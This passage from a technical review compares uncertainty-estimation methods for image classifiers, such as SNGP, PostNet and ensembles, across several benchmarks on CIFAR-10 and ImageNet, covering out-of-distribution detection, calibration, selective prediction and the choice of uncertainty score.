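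AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, had effects of similar size on the baseline. It also takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the baseline's calibration error on corrupted images to 0.035, well below SNGP's 0.099, and raised accuracy on them from 79.0% to 87.5%. The baseline with AugMix also detected CIFAR-100 images better than SNGP without it (0.923 against 0.902) and SVHN images about as well (0.958 against 0.960). When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP without AugMix was still better calibrated and better at detecting SVHN images. SNGP with AugMix also worked well, scoring 0.976 for detecting SVHN images after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.870 after training on CIFAR-100.

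### SNGP on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-50 and, again, ten runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on corrupted images | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2% | 0.032 | 0.103 | 0.939 |
| Dropout | 76.6% | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.919 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.857 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 76.4% | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.960 |
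| Gaussian process layer only | 76.0% | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.930 |
| SNGP | 76.1% | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.930 |

SNGP had the lowest calibration error, slightly below the deep ensemble's, and lost almost no accuracy. This is good evidence that SNGP can handle 1,000 classes, which DUQ could not do well. The ensemble was still better on cross-entropy, which reflects both accuracy and calibration. The Gaussian process layer again accounted for most of the improvement.

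Liu and colleagues did not test any of these networks on images of new classes, so the ImageNet results concern calibration. All the inventors' evidence for OOD detection on photographs comes from 32-by-32-pixel images.

### How the score affected SNGP's lead

Liu and colleagues also applied other scores to their CIFAR networks, so the effect of SNGP can be separated from that of the score. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, replacing the baseline with SNGP raised the AUROC from 0.799 to 0.846 under maximum probability. Keeping the baseline but switching to the Dempster–Shafer score raised it nearly as much, to 0.841. Making both changes raised it to 0.894, so SNGP still improved on the baseline when both used the Dempster–Shafer score.

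With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, the Dempster–Shafer score reversed the order, with the baseline at 0.804 and SNGP at 0.784. In the 2020 paper, with the same datasets and score, SNGP had led the baseline by 0.056 in AUPR. The two papers used different metrics and versions of SNGP, so their results cannot be compared exactly, but a lead that disappears between papers from largely the same group is weak evidence for the method on that task.

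HetSNGP adds a model of label noise to this design. Fortuin and colleagues report that it outperformed their baseline methods on several difficult datasets, including CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A (natural photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong). An ensemble of HetSNGP networks also outperformed other ensembles. All three datasets contain known classes, so these results concern predictions on difficult images rather than the detection of new classes.

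### PostNet on natural images

Charpentier and colleagues tested PostNet on two image datasets and two datasets of measurements. They split each dataset into training, validation and test sets in five different ways, and searched for good settings for both PostNet and the competing methods. Because they wanted to avoid using OOD training data, they gave the prior networks random noise instead of real unfamiliar images.

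They used two scores for OOD detection. For every method, the first was the maximum probability of the mean prediction. The second was meant to capture epistemic uncertainty and differed by method. For PostNet and the prior networks it was the total evidence, and for dropout it was the variance of the predicted class's probability over ten samples. The table shows AUPR out of 100 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers from SVHN. The prior network in the table is the later version, with the reversed divergence.

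| Network | Method | Accuracy | Maximum probability | Evidence or variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Dropout | 71.7% | 72.9 | 41.7 |
| Small convolutional | Prior network | 62.9% | 67.1 | 56.6 |
| Small convolutional | PostNet | 76.5% | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| VGG16 | Dropout | 82.8% | 51.4 | 53.6 |
| VGG16 | Prior network | 64.8% | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| VGG16 | PostNet | 84.9% | 80.2 | 77.7 |

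In the last column, PostNet with the small network is 31 points ahead of dropout, but the two results use different uncertainty scores. When both methods use maximum probability, they tie. The small-network results are therefore no evidence that PostNet's distribution detects house numbers better than dropout's mean prediction.

With VGG16, PostNet leads by 29 points under maximum probability, so the choice of score cannot explain its advantage. The dropout results are puzzling because a larger and more accurate network detected house numbers much less well than the small one, and because dropout's scores barely changed when the house-number images were multiplied by 255 (51.39 became 51.38, and 53.64 became 53.66). A rescaling that large should have altered the predictions, so these two rows deserve some caution.

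The prior networks were weak baselines. The original version, trained with VGG16, classified only 27% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the later one 65%. Their low accuracy supports the criticism that prior networks need realistic OOD images, but outperforming a classifier that has not learned its main task is little evidence that PostNet works well.

PostNet's evidence did no better than its own maximum probability on any of the natural image sets. On MNIST the two scores were almost equal, and both exceeded 94 against clothing and Japanese characters. In a further comparison of encoders on CIFAR-10, maximum probability scored 79.9 and evidence 72.3 with a ResNet, compared with 72.2 and 57.7 with a small convolutional encoder. The density model was designed to supply the total evidence, but maximum probability, which any ordinary classifier can provide, worked better on these images.

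The results on measurement data were more favourable to the evidence score. On the motor-current data, with two classes left out of training, PostNet scored 88.7 using evidence and 72.9 using maximum probability. A deep ensemble scored about 50 using either maximum probability or variance. PostNet therefore had a large lead when both methods used maximum probability, and a larger one when it used evidence.

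### PostNet's calibration and extreme inputs

Charpentier and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the distance between the mean prediction and the correct label, so lower is better. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, PostNet scored 22.8 and dropout scored 27.2. PostNet also classified two percentage points more images correctly, which lowers the Brier score even if calibration stays the same. On the motor data, the deep ensemble scored 2.5 and the standard PostNet scored 5.5, although a PostNet with a more flexible flow scored 1.4.

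Charpentier and colleagues report a score they call confidence calibration, which is closer to correctness prediction because it checks only whether correct predictions rank above wrong ones. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, PostNet scored 97.8 and dropout 97.2 when confidence was measured by maximum probability. They also corrupted the CIFAR-10 images with increasing severity. PostNet's confidence fell the most, while the other methods stayed about as confident even as their accuracy dropped.

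The most extreme results came from inputs on an abnormal numerical scale. Charpentier and colleagues trained the networks on pixel values between 0 and 1, then tested them on SVHN house numbers with values between 0 and 255. PostNet's evidence scored 100 with the small network and 99.3 with VGG16. The prior network scored 17.8 with the small network, while guessing would score about 32, given 12,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 26,032 SVHN test images. A score of 17.8 is the lowest possible with those numbers of images, and it means that the prior network assigned more evidence to every abnormal input than to any ordinary photograph.

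This test supports the argument for a fixed budget of evidence but is less informative about unfamiliar objects. Pixel values of 255 instead of 1 are more likely to come from a bug in the image-preparation software than from an unfamiliar object, and a simple check on the input range would catch them. On house numbers at the normal scale, PostNet's best score was 80.2, obtained using maximum probability.

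## Independent comparisons with the cross-entropy baseline

Since the inventors' own experiments, other researchers have compared the methods under common conditions.

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) compared SNGP, DUQ, DDU and other single-pass methods, one of which they had invented, with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. They measured whether each method's uncertainty score tracks the model's performance as the images gradually change, which they called calibration under shift. A good OOD detector need not have this property, since a separate program could recognise unfamiliar images without any information about which ones the classifier gets wrong.

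Postels and colleagues tested the methods on corrupted photographs and on street scenes, some from a driving simulator, in which the network labels every pixel. The methods detected out-of-distribution images well but were poorly calibrated under distribution shift. Postels and colleagues concluded that this poor calibration made many of the methods less practical. Some of the techniques for preserving information in the features were only weakly related to either detection or calibration.

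The 2020 paper on SNGP reports calibration error on corrupted CIFAR images, so Postels and colleagues were not quite right that SNGP's inventors had measured calibration only on familiar images. But the 2020 paper measured how well calibrated the confidence of the mean prediction was, whereas Postels and colleagues examined the epistemic score itself.

### The design of the 2024 benchmark

Mucsányi and colleagues used the same backbones for all nineteen methods. On ImageNet, they started from one pretrained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned it with each method for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The baseline was 78.5% accurate. On CIFAR-10, they trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 from random weights, for 250 epochs with SNGP, GP and DDU and for 200 with most other methods. The deep ensemble had five members.

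Mucsányi and colleagues tuned each method with an automated search over ten combinations of learning rate, weight decay and sometimes the method's own settings. They kept the combination with the best AUROC for correctness prediction on held-out images and ran it with five random seeds.

They scored each distributional method with up to fourteen estimators and reported the best one for each task. This shows what a method can achieve with a well-chosen estimator, but it favours methods with more estimators to choose from. For the baseline, most of the fourteen estimators either coincide or equal zero. A small lead over the baseline could therefore come from the wider choice alone.

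### Detecting corrupted images

The OOD images in this benchmark are corrupted copies of ordinary test images. At severity two on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis method ranked first, the shallow ensemble was the best distributional method, and DDU ranked last with an AUROC of 0.675. SNGP therefore ranked between the shallow ensemble and DDU.

The Mahalanobis method had an advantage because it alone had learned from images corrupted at severity two. PostNet's inventors had made a similar objection to prior networks. At severity three, the shallow and deep ensembles overtook the Mahalanobis method, and at severities four and five it fell below the baseline. All the methods, including the baseline, detected corrupted images better as the corruption became more severe, but the Mahalanobis method improved least.

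The shallow ensemble's lead over the cross-entropy baseline depended on the estimator. When Mucsányi and colleagues used the scores from the entropy split instead of the best scores, the ensemble performed about as well as the baseline.

DDU's last place is relevant to SNGP because both methods use spectral normalisation to preserve distances. However, mild corruption may be an unfair test of distance preservation. Slight blur or noise changes the pixel values only a little, and the upper bound in SNGP's distance condition is meant to keep such changes from moving the features far. A perfectly distance-aware classifier should therefore treat a slightly blurred photograph of a cat much like the original. This is sensible behaviour, but the test counts it as a failure.

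On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis method again led at severity two, by a wide margin. The other methods ranked differently than they did on ImageNet.

### Predicting errors

Most methods were within 0.014 AUROC of the baseline at predicting which ImageNet images the classifier would get wrong. Newer methods such as HET-XL did no better than deep ensembles or dropout. PostNet and EDL did considerably better than the rest. Their lead held at every level of corruption and grew with its severity.

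But both of them classified fewer images correctly, and that can raise the AUROC by itself. For example, if a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and its 20 errors have a higher uncertainty than 85% of the correctly classified images on average, its AUROC is 0.85. A second classifier makes the same errors plus ten more, on unclear images that each have a higher uncertainty than 95% of the correctly classified ones. If the 20 original errors keep their average of 85%, the second classifier's AUROC is (20 × 0.85 + 10 × 0.95)/30 = 0.88. Its accuracy is ten percentage points lower, but its AUROC is higher by more than twice the 0.014 that separates most methods from the baseline.

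Mucsányi and colleagues found that PostNet and EDL lost their advantage when all methods had to reach similar accuracy. The tuning may have contributed to the original advantage, because the search optimised correctness AUROC and did not penalise settings that raised it while lowering accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, most methods had an AUROC within 0.02 of the baseline's, and the best reached about 0.95. The distributional methods, which need more compute, tended to do better there than the deterministic ones.

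### Refusing uncertain images

Every method except Mahalanobis had an area under the accuracy–coverage curve above 0.91 on ImageNet, and only a few beat the cross-entropy baseline. PostNet's better ranking of errors did not make up for its lower accuracy.

Mucsányi and colleagues describe this task as saturated. With the baseline's accuracy of 78.5%, a random order would give an area of 0.785, and an order that put every error first would give about 0.975. The methods could still improve somewhat, but they cannot reach that maximum, because nobody can predict all the errors on images that are ambiguous even to people. On CIFAR-10, every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.99, so the scores barely distinguish them.

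They also computed two versions of the area that correct for accuracy, and SNGP and PostNet ranked quite differently under the two. One version correlated almost perfectly with correctness prediction (0.98 across methods and estimators), while the other stayed close to the uncorrected area. A claim that SNGP is good or bad at refusal after allowing for accuracy therefore means little unless the correction formula is given.

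### Calibration

Laplace and temperature scaling ranked errors only about as well as the baseline, but their expected calibration error on ImageNet was much lower. Both use held-out images to adjust how confident the predictions are. Mucsányi and colleagues also evaluated the predicted probability of being correct with a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. On that measure, most methods beat the baseline on ImageNet at every level of corruption, and EDL did best.

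The baseline's main weakness is therefore the size of its probabilities rather than their ranking. Temperature scaling corrects much of this error without a second-order distribution.

At corruption severity one, the shallow ensemble became better calibrated on ImageNet but much worse calibrated on CIFAR-10, where the baseline also deteriorated. The AUROC for predicting correctness fell with accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis, even when accuracy fell below 25%. The CIFAR-10 results therefore support the concern that Postels and colleagues raised about shifted data, but the corrupted ImageNet results do not. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's much wider range of training images may explain the difference.

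### Agreement with human labels

On ImageNet, almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the disagreement among annotators. The Mahalanobis score had almost no correlation with it. Mucsányi and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a score for unfamiliarity should not rise merely because an image is ambiguous. They suggest using the Mahalanobis score for epistemic uncertainty and the baseline's own uncertainty for aleatoric uncertainty. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15.

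Neither method in that pair needs a second-order distribution. But the Mahalanobis method reliably detects only the kind of corruption it was trained on, so the pair separates the two kinds of uncertainty only as far as a developer can anticipate what will go wrong.

On CIFAR-10, a network with an extra output for predicting its own correctness agreed best with the annotators. SWAG and loss prediction were also among the best methods on CIFAR-10, although both were below the baseline on ImageNet.

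### Spread and the amount of training data

In a smaller experiment, Mucsányi and colleagues trained the distributional methods on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10. This partly tests whether the methods meet Bengs and colleagues' requirement that epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate. The table shows average values on the test images.

| Method | Mutual information, 10% of the data | Mutual information, all the data | Average entropy, 10% of the data | Average entropy, all the data |
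|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.161 | 0.037 | 0.235 | 0.084 |
| Shallow ensemble | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.228 | 0.076 |
| SNGP | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.201 | 0.058 |
| PostNet | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.480 | 0.118 |

Mutual information fell for all four methods, as it should. Average entropy also fell, by a factor of three or more in most cases, as it had in most of the tests by Wimmer and colleagues.

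With a tenth of the data, the deep ensemble's members disagreed ten times as much as SNGP's samples and over a hundred times as much as the shallow ensemble's heads. With all the data, the three lower-compute methods produced almost no spread on familiar images, so their predictions on these were nearly the same as a single network's.

### Transfer from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Most of the evidence in the papers that introduced these methods comes from CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, so it matters whether method rankings on CIFAR-10 predict those on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked all combinations of method and estimator on both datasets. The table shows how well the two rankings agreed on the main measures.

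| Measure | Rank correlation between datasets |
|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.610 |
| Accuracy–coverage area | 0.531 |
| Correctness prediction | 0.515 |
| OOD detection | 0.368 |
| Accuracy | 0.220 |
| Agreement with annotators | 0.084 |

The correlation was below 0.5 for nine of thirteen measures, and the best method changed for nine. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because small random differences can reorder methods when most are within 0.02 of one another. The experiments changed the backbone and training procedure along with the dataset, so dataset size may not be the cause of the low correlations. Even so, the low correlations make SNGP's or PostNet's success on CIFAR-10 weak evidence of how well it would work in a large classifier.

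### Running time

The table gives the average time for a forward pass on one batch of ImageNet images.

| Method | Seconds per batch | Relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.061 | 1.0 |
| Shallow ensemble | 0.065 | 1.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.077 | 1.3 |
| PostNet | 0.085 | 1.4 |
| SNGP | 0.092 | 1.5 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.393 | 6.4 |
| Deep ensemble (five members) | 0.482 | 7.9 |
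| Mahalanobis | 1.541 | 25 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.118 | 35 |
| DDU | 2.387 | 39 |

Temperature scaling adds only one division per logit to the baseline, yet its measured time was 25% longer, so differences of that size between the fast methods are probably noise. Mahalanobis and DDU do not sample predictions, but they were slow in this implementation.

### A benchmark with new classes

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on images of classes that were absent from training, unlike corrupted photographs, which still show known classes. Probly is a software library that adds uncertainty methods to existing models.

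For ImageNet, the two "near" out-of-distribution sets were SSB-hard, whose classes were chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's, and NINCO, whose images people checked individually to make sure no ImageNet class appeared. The two "far" sets were close-up textures and iNaturalist's images of plants and animals. For CIFAR-10, the near set was CIFAR-100, and the far sets were MNIST, SVHN, textures and scenes.

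Hofman and colleagues chose the estimator by task, scoring refusal by total uncertainty and OOD detection by epistemic uncertainty. For methods that produce samples, these are the entropy of the mean prediction and mutual information, respectively. PostNet used one minus its maximum probability for refusal and K/β₀ for OOD detection. The cross-entropy baseline makes only one prediction, so its score has to be computed from that.

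The benchmark's shallow ensemble, SubEnsemble, has ten linear heads on a shared backbone. Hofman and colleagues trained only the heads. The table shows the area under the accuracy–rejection curve (the same as the accuracy–coverage area) and the AUROC for OOD detection.

| Method | ImageNet: refusal | Near OOD | Far OOD | CIFAR-10: refusal | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
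| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| SubEnsemble | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.994 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| PostNet | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

Hofman and colleagues conclude that the baseline is highly competitive at refusal but that several methods clearly outperform it on far OOD images. They name a deep ensemble and another method that trains ten networks. None of the three methods in this report beat the baseline in any ImageNet column, and on CIFAR-10 only the SubEnsemble did, by 0.001 at refusal. On ImageNet, PostNet detected new classes only slightly better than guessing.

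Temperature scaling raised the far-OOD result on ImageNet from 0.779 to 0.803 and lowered the refusal result from 0.927 to 0.914. It cannot change any predicted class, so both effects should come from a change in the order of the scores. With three or more classes, using one temperature for all images can change that order. For example, logits of (4, 3, −10) give a top probability of 0.73, and logits of (3, 1.2, 1.2) give 0.75. After division by 4, the top probabilities are 0.55 and 0.44, so the first image now has the higher one. Replacing the network's head with SNGP or PostNet, by contrast, did not improve OOD detection on ImageNet.

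Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses which images people label next. They started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. An ordinary network's accuracy, averaged over the rounds, was 0.794 with randomly chosen images and 0.815 when it chose those with the smallest gap between the two most probable classes. When the other models chose images by their epistemic scores, the SubEnsemble averaged 0.808, PostNet 0.795 and SNGP 0.739.

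The deep ensemble reached 0.843, but most of its lead came from being a better classifier. Even with randomly chosen images, it performed as well as the ordinary network did with images selected by that network.

### The ten heads

As the convexity argument about shallow ensembles predicts, the SubEnsemble's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.50. With the CIFAR-10 settings that Hofman and colleagues list, weight decay over about 70,000 training steps would shrink even the most persistent differences between the heads to less than a millionth of their initial size, so any remaining disagreement would be mostly noise. Two other disagreement scores also had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55 on every OOD set.

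Training on ImageNet was shorter, about 12,500 steps, and the heads kept some useful disagreement there. How useful depended on the images.

| OOD set | SubEnsemble | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 0.559 | 0.683 | 0.717 |
| NINCO (near) | 0.803 | 0.822 | 0.849 |
| Textures (far) | 0.815 | 0.752 | 0.825 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 0.651 | 0.781 | 0.815 |

The ten heads detected textures almost as well as ten full networks did, but they were much worse on plants and animals. A plausible reason is that a close-up of a texture activates unusual combinations of features, whereas an unknown bird produces much the same features as the birds in ImageNet, so the linear heads' predictions for it differ little from one another.

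### Where the two benchmarks agree

The benchmarks differ in almost every choice that could affect the results.

| | Mucsányi and colleagues | Hofman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training | Pretrained ResNet-50, 50 epochs | Pretrained ResNet-50, 20 epochs |
| CIFAR-10 network | Wide ResNet-28-10 | ResNet-18 |
| Runs | 5 | 3 |
| OOD images | Corrupted copies of test images | New classes |
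| Estimator | Best for each method and task | Fixed by the task |
| Settings | Searched for each method | Mostly from the original papers |
| Shallow ensemble | Backbone and heads trained on the loss of the mean | Only the heads trained |

Even so, in both benchmarks an ordinary network is hard to beat at refusal, and PostNet does worse than it on ImageNet. PostNet predicted errors well in the 2024 benchmark, which does not conflict with its poor results in the later one, because Hofman and colleagues did not measure error prediction separately from accuracy.

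The results conflict most clearly on shallow ensembles, which led the distributional methods in one benchmark and fell below the baseline in the other. The choice of estimator explains part of this, since the 2024 lead also disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues used mutual information, but it doesn't explain why the SubEnsemble fell so far below the baseline. A likely cause is that only the SubEnsemble's heads were trained, whereas the 2024 version computes the loss on the mean of the heads, which lets them differ and lets the backbone adapt to them. The change from corruptions to new classes could also matter, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

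For refusal on ImageNet, nearly all of the SubEnsemble's deficit comes from the estimator. When Hofman and colleagues replaced the entropy of its mean prediction with one minus the maximum probability, the area rose from 0.902 to about 0.925, close to the baseline's 0.927. The same change raised SNGP's area only from 0.892 to 0.896, so most of SNGP's deficit must come from its predictions or from something else that both scores share.

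SNGP's OOD results need similar caution because Hofman and colleagues used mutual information, whereas SNGP's inventors used the Dempster–Shafer score in 2020 and maximum probability in 2022. Hofman and colleagues' results show that SNGP does worse with mutual information than an ordinary network does with its own score, but they don't show that SNGP would do worse if both used the same score.

### Measuring regret instead

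Both benchmarks use OOD detection as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue that common epistemic scores estimate something else. Mutual information, for example, estimates the regret, which is a model's extra loss on an image compared with the best possible predictor. With cross-entropy, the regret is KL(π*‖π̄), the KL divergence between the true probabilities π* and the prediction π̄, and the rest of the expected loss, H(π*), is aleatoric.

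Suppose annotators split 80 to 20 over one image and the network predicts (0.6, 0.4). The expected loss is 0.59, of which 0.50 is aleatoric and 0.09 is regret. On a second image, the annotators split evenly and the network predicts (0.55, 0.45). The expected loss is then 0.70, but only 0.005 of it is regret. A classifier that declines to classify some images to avoid errors should decline the second image first, but the first matters more for finding predictions that a better model could improve.

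Paplhám and colleagues prove that these are the two ends of one family of tasks. If a user limits both the average loss and the average regret on the accepted images, and wants to accept as many as possible, the best score is

(1 − λ) · aleatoric + λ · regret

for some λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½, the score ranks images by their total loss, and at λ = 1 it ranks them by regret alone. In the example, the order of the two images changes at a λ of about 0.69.

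OOD detection does not belong to this family. Its ideal score is the ratio of an image's probability density among OOD images to its density among training images. That ratio does not involve the classifier, which expresses mathematically the point that Postels and colleagues made in 2022.

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods from probly. To measure regret, they used datasets with several human labels per image, including CIFAR-10H, and treated the label frequencies as the true probabilities. The ranking of methods by regret was quite different from the rankings for OOD detection and active learning, and some methods were near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. Each task's ranking was stable across seeds, so random variation does not explain these differences.

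The label frequencies are estimates from about 51 labels per image in CIFAR-10H. For an image whose labels are split between two classes, sampling error adds roughly 0.01 to the measured regret on average, which is twice the regret of the second image in the example. The test can identify images on which a network is badly wrong, but it can't measure small regrets reliably. It also relies on probly's implementations, so any fault in those would affect both studies.

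In the 2024 benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues treated a high correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic scores as a failure to separate them. Paplhám and colleagues also weaken this criticism by arguing that the true quantities may be correlated too, for instance if a network makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images.

### Effects of fine-tuning and tuning

Both benchmarks fine-tuned a pretrained network on ImageNet, which may put SNGP at a disadvantage because its spectral normalisation is meant to shape the backbone throughout training. A network pretrained without that constraint may already have collapsed features that SNGP needs to keep apart, and limiting the weights afterwards cannot restore information the network no longer extracts. If a layer's norm starts above the limit, the first adjustment also rescales weights that later layers depend on. The baseline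 avoids these problems because its pretrained backbone already suits an ordinary linear head.

The size of this handicap is unclear. SNGP's inventors reported ImageNet accuracy only 0.1 percentage points below their baseline's, so a well-trained SNGP need not lose much accuracy. But SNGP also trailed the baseline in probly's CIFAR-10 tests, and pretraining cannot explain that result because Hofman and colleagues trained every network from random weights.

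Fine-tuning may also weaken deep ensembles. On ImageNet, the ten ensemble members in probly all started from the same weights and differed only through the randomness of training. Members trained from separate random weights would probably disagree more, so the deep ensemble's lead over the baseline could be larger than it is in the benchmark.

SNGP has more settings than the baseline, including the limit on the spectral norm, the treatment of batch normalisation and the width of the kernel. If typical distances between features are well above or below the kernel's width, the variance is almost the same for every image and cannot rank them. In probly's ImageNet version, the entries of the random matrix W have a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1, which makes the kernel 20 times as wide. Two images whose features are 20 units apart then have a similarity of 0.61, compared with practically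 zero under the standard kernel.

Mucsányi and colleagues gave each method the same ten search steps, which explore a method with many settings less thoroughly than one with few. They also tuned the learning rate and weight decay for correctness prediction, so a method designed to detect unfamiliar images may have been given settings suited to a different task. Hofman and colleagues did not tune each method's settings, and the values they took from the original papers often came from other networks and datasets.

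## The same model scored with different estimators

Two methods differ in both the trained model and the estimator that computes an uncertainty score from its output. To isolate the estimator's effect, Mucsányi and colleagues took several models from their benchmark and applied different estimators to each. Each model's predicted classes stay the same, so any change in its results comes from the estimator.

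### Changing only the score

The table lists what happened. "Disagreement" covers mutual information and the expected divergence from the central prediction.

| Trained model | Task | Effect of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow ensemble | Detecting corrupted ImageNet images | Best distributional method with its best score, level with the baseline with mutual information |
| Shallow ensemble | Detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Level with the baseline or below it with mutual information |
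| GP (SNGP without spectral normalisation) | Detecting corrupted ImageNet images | Average entropy clearly beats disagreement |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Detecting corrupted ImageNet images | Scores start level, but disagreement falls behind as corruption grows |
| Deep ensemble | Predicting errors on ImageNet | Disagreement does worse than the other scores |
| HET-XL | Predicting errors on ImageNet | All scores do about equally well |

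The shallow ensemble also lost its advantage in agreement with human annotators when Mucsányi and colleagues used average entropy, the theoretically recommended score for that task. Its good benchmark results are therefore not evidence that its heads disagree more on unfamiliar images. The results may come from a better mean prediction or from having more scores to choose from.

The dropout result may arise because heavier corruption can make the passes agree on an uncertain prediction, which lowers the mutual information. For example, if two passes predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) under mild corruption, the entropy of the mean is 0.61 and the mutual information is 0.10. If both passes predict (0.5, 0.5) under heavier corruption, the entropy rises to 0.69 but the mutual information falls to zero.

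Mucsányi and colleagues also tested each part of the entropy split on the task meant for the other. On ImageNet, average entropy was almost always better than mutual information at detecting corrupted images, although it is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information matched the annotators' disagreement notably well. They conclude that developers should choose the estimator by testing it, as they would any other setting, because they found no intuition that consistently led to the best one.

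Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment of this kind, covering more scores, in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They trained six kinds of model, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, with ten runs of each. They represented each model's predictions both as the usual second-order distribution, with equal weight on every prediction, and as a credal set. The credal set contains every probability vector that stays within the range of the predictions for each class. For example, if two members predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the set allows 0.5 to 0.7 for the first class, 0.2 to 0.4 for the second and exactly 0.1 for the third.

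Three epistemic scores were computed from each representation. For the distribution, these were mutual information, the variance of the probabilities and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions lie from the best single central vector. For the credal set, the entropy difference is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Maximum mean imprecision is the widest range of probability that the set allows for any group of classes. The generalised Hartley measure is higher for sets that leave open which of many classes is correct. The table shows averages over the six kinds of model. The networks in the first three columns were trained on CIFAR-10, and those in the last on photographs of ships.

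| Score | CIFAR-10: refusal | SVHN as OOD | Clothing as OOD | Corrupted ship images as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.825 |
| Variance of the probabilities | 0.982 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.830 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.982 | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
| Entropy difference | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.793 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.982 | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.846 |
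| Generalised Hartley | 0.982 | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.856 |

Neither representation was better overall. Replacing mutual information with the Wasserstein distance raised the AUROC on SVHN by 0.052 without changing any predictions. For a rough comparison, replacing an ordinary network with SNGP raised it by 0.014 in the 2022 experiments of Liu and colleagues, who also trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

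The choice of score mattered much less for refusal. Wang and colleagues point out that different scores can lead a model to refuse nearly the same images, and that accuracy was already high before any refusals. They suggest that the Wasserstein distance works well because it measures geometric spread directly, but their experiment does not test this explanation.

The study did not include shallow ensembles, SNGP or PostNet. It also compared only six scores, all meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the entropy of the mean would have done better still. The generalised Hartley measure sums over every subset of the classes, which is feasible for ten classes (1,024 subsets) but not for ImageNet's 1,000.

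### Why the scores rank images alike

Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve distributional methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations between average entropy and mutual information ranging from 0.78 to 0.99. The shallow ensemble had the lowest correlation. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve methods were at 0.93 or above. Adding corrupted images, which should raise epistemic uncertainty in particular, lowered the ImageNet correlations only slightly.

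Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet. A network has less training data for them, so its epistemic uncertainty about them should be higher. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced average entropy with the entropy of the human labels and correlated that with each model's disagreement. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the much higher correlations between the two estimates come from a fault in the decomposition rather than from the data.

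The comparison is weaker than it looks, because human labels are a noisy measure with many ties. Even the best predictors of the annotators' disagreement on ImageNet mostly had correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 with it. Suppose average entropy has a correlation of 0.46 with the labels and 0.95 with mutual information. If the labels carry no information about the difference between the two scores, mutual information should have a correlation of about 0.46 × 0.95 = 0.44 with the labels. We should therefore expect a figure near 0.45 if the two scores are nearly interchangeable. This figure does not show how strongly the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are related.

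The mathematics of the softmax offers a more direct explanation. When the predictions differ only slightly, mutual information is approximately

½ Σₖ Varₘ(πₖ) / π̄ₖ

In the benchmark's version of SNGP, every logit for an image has the same variance, σ², and the logits vary independently. A small change in the logits alters πₖ by πₖ times the difference between the change in logit k and the probability-weighted average change. Substituting the resulting variances gives

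mutual information ≈ (σ²/2) · (1 − Σₖ π̄ₖ²)

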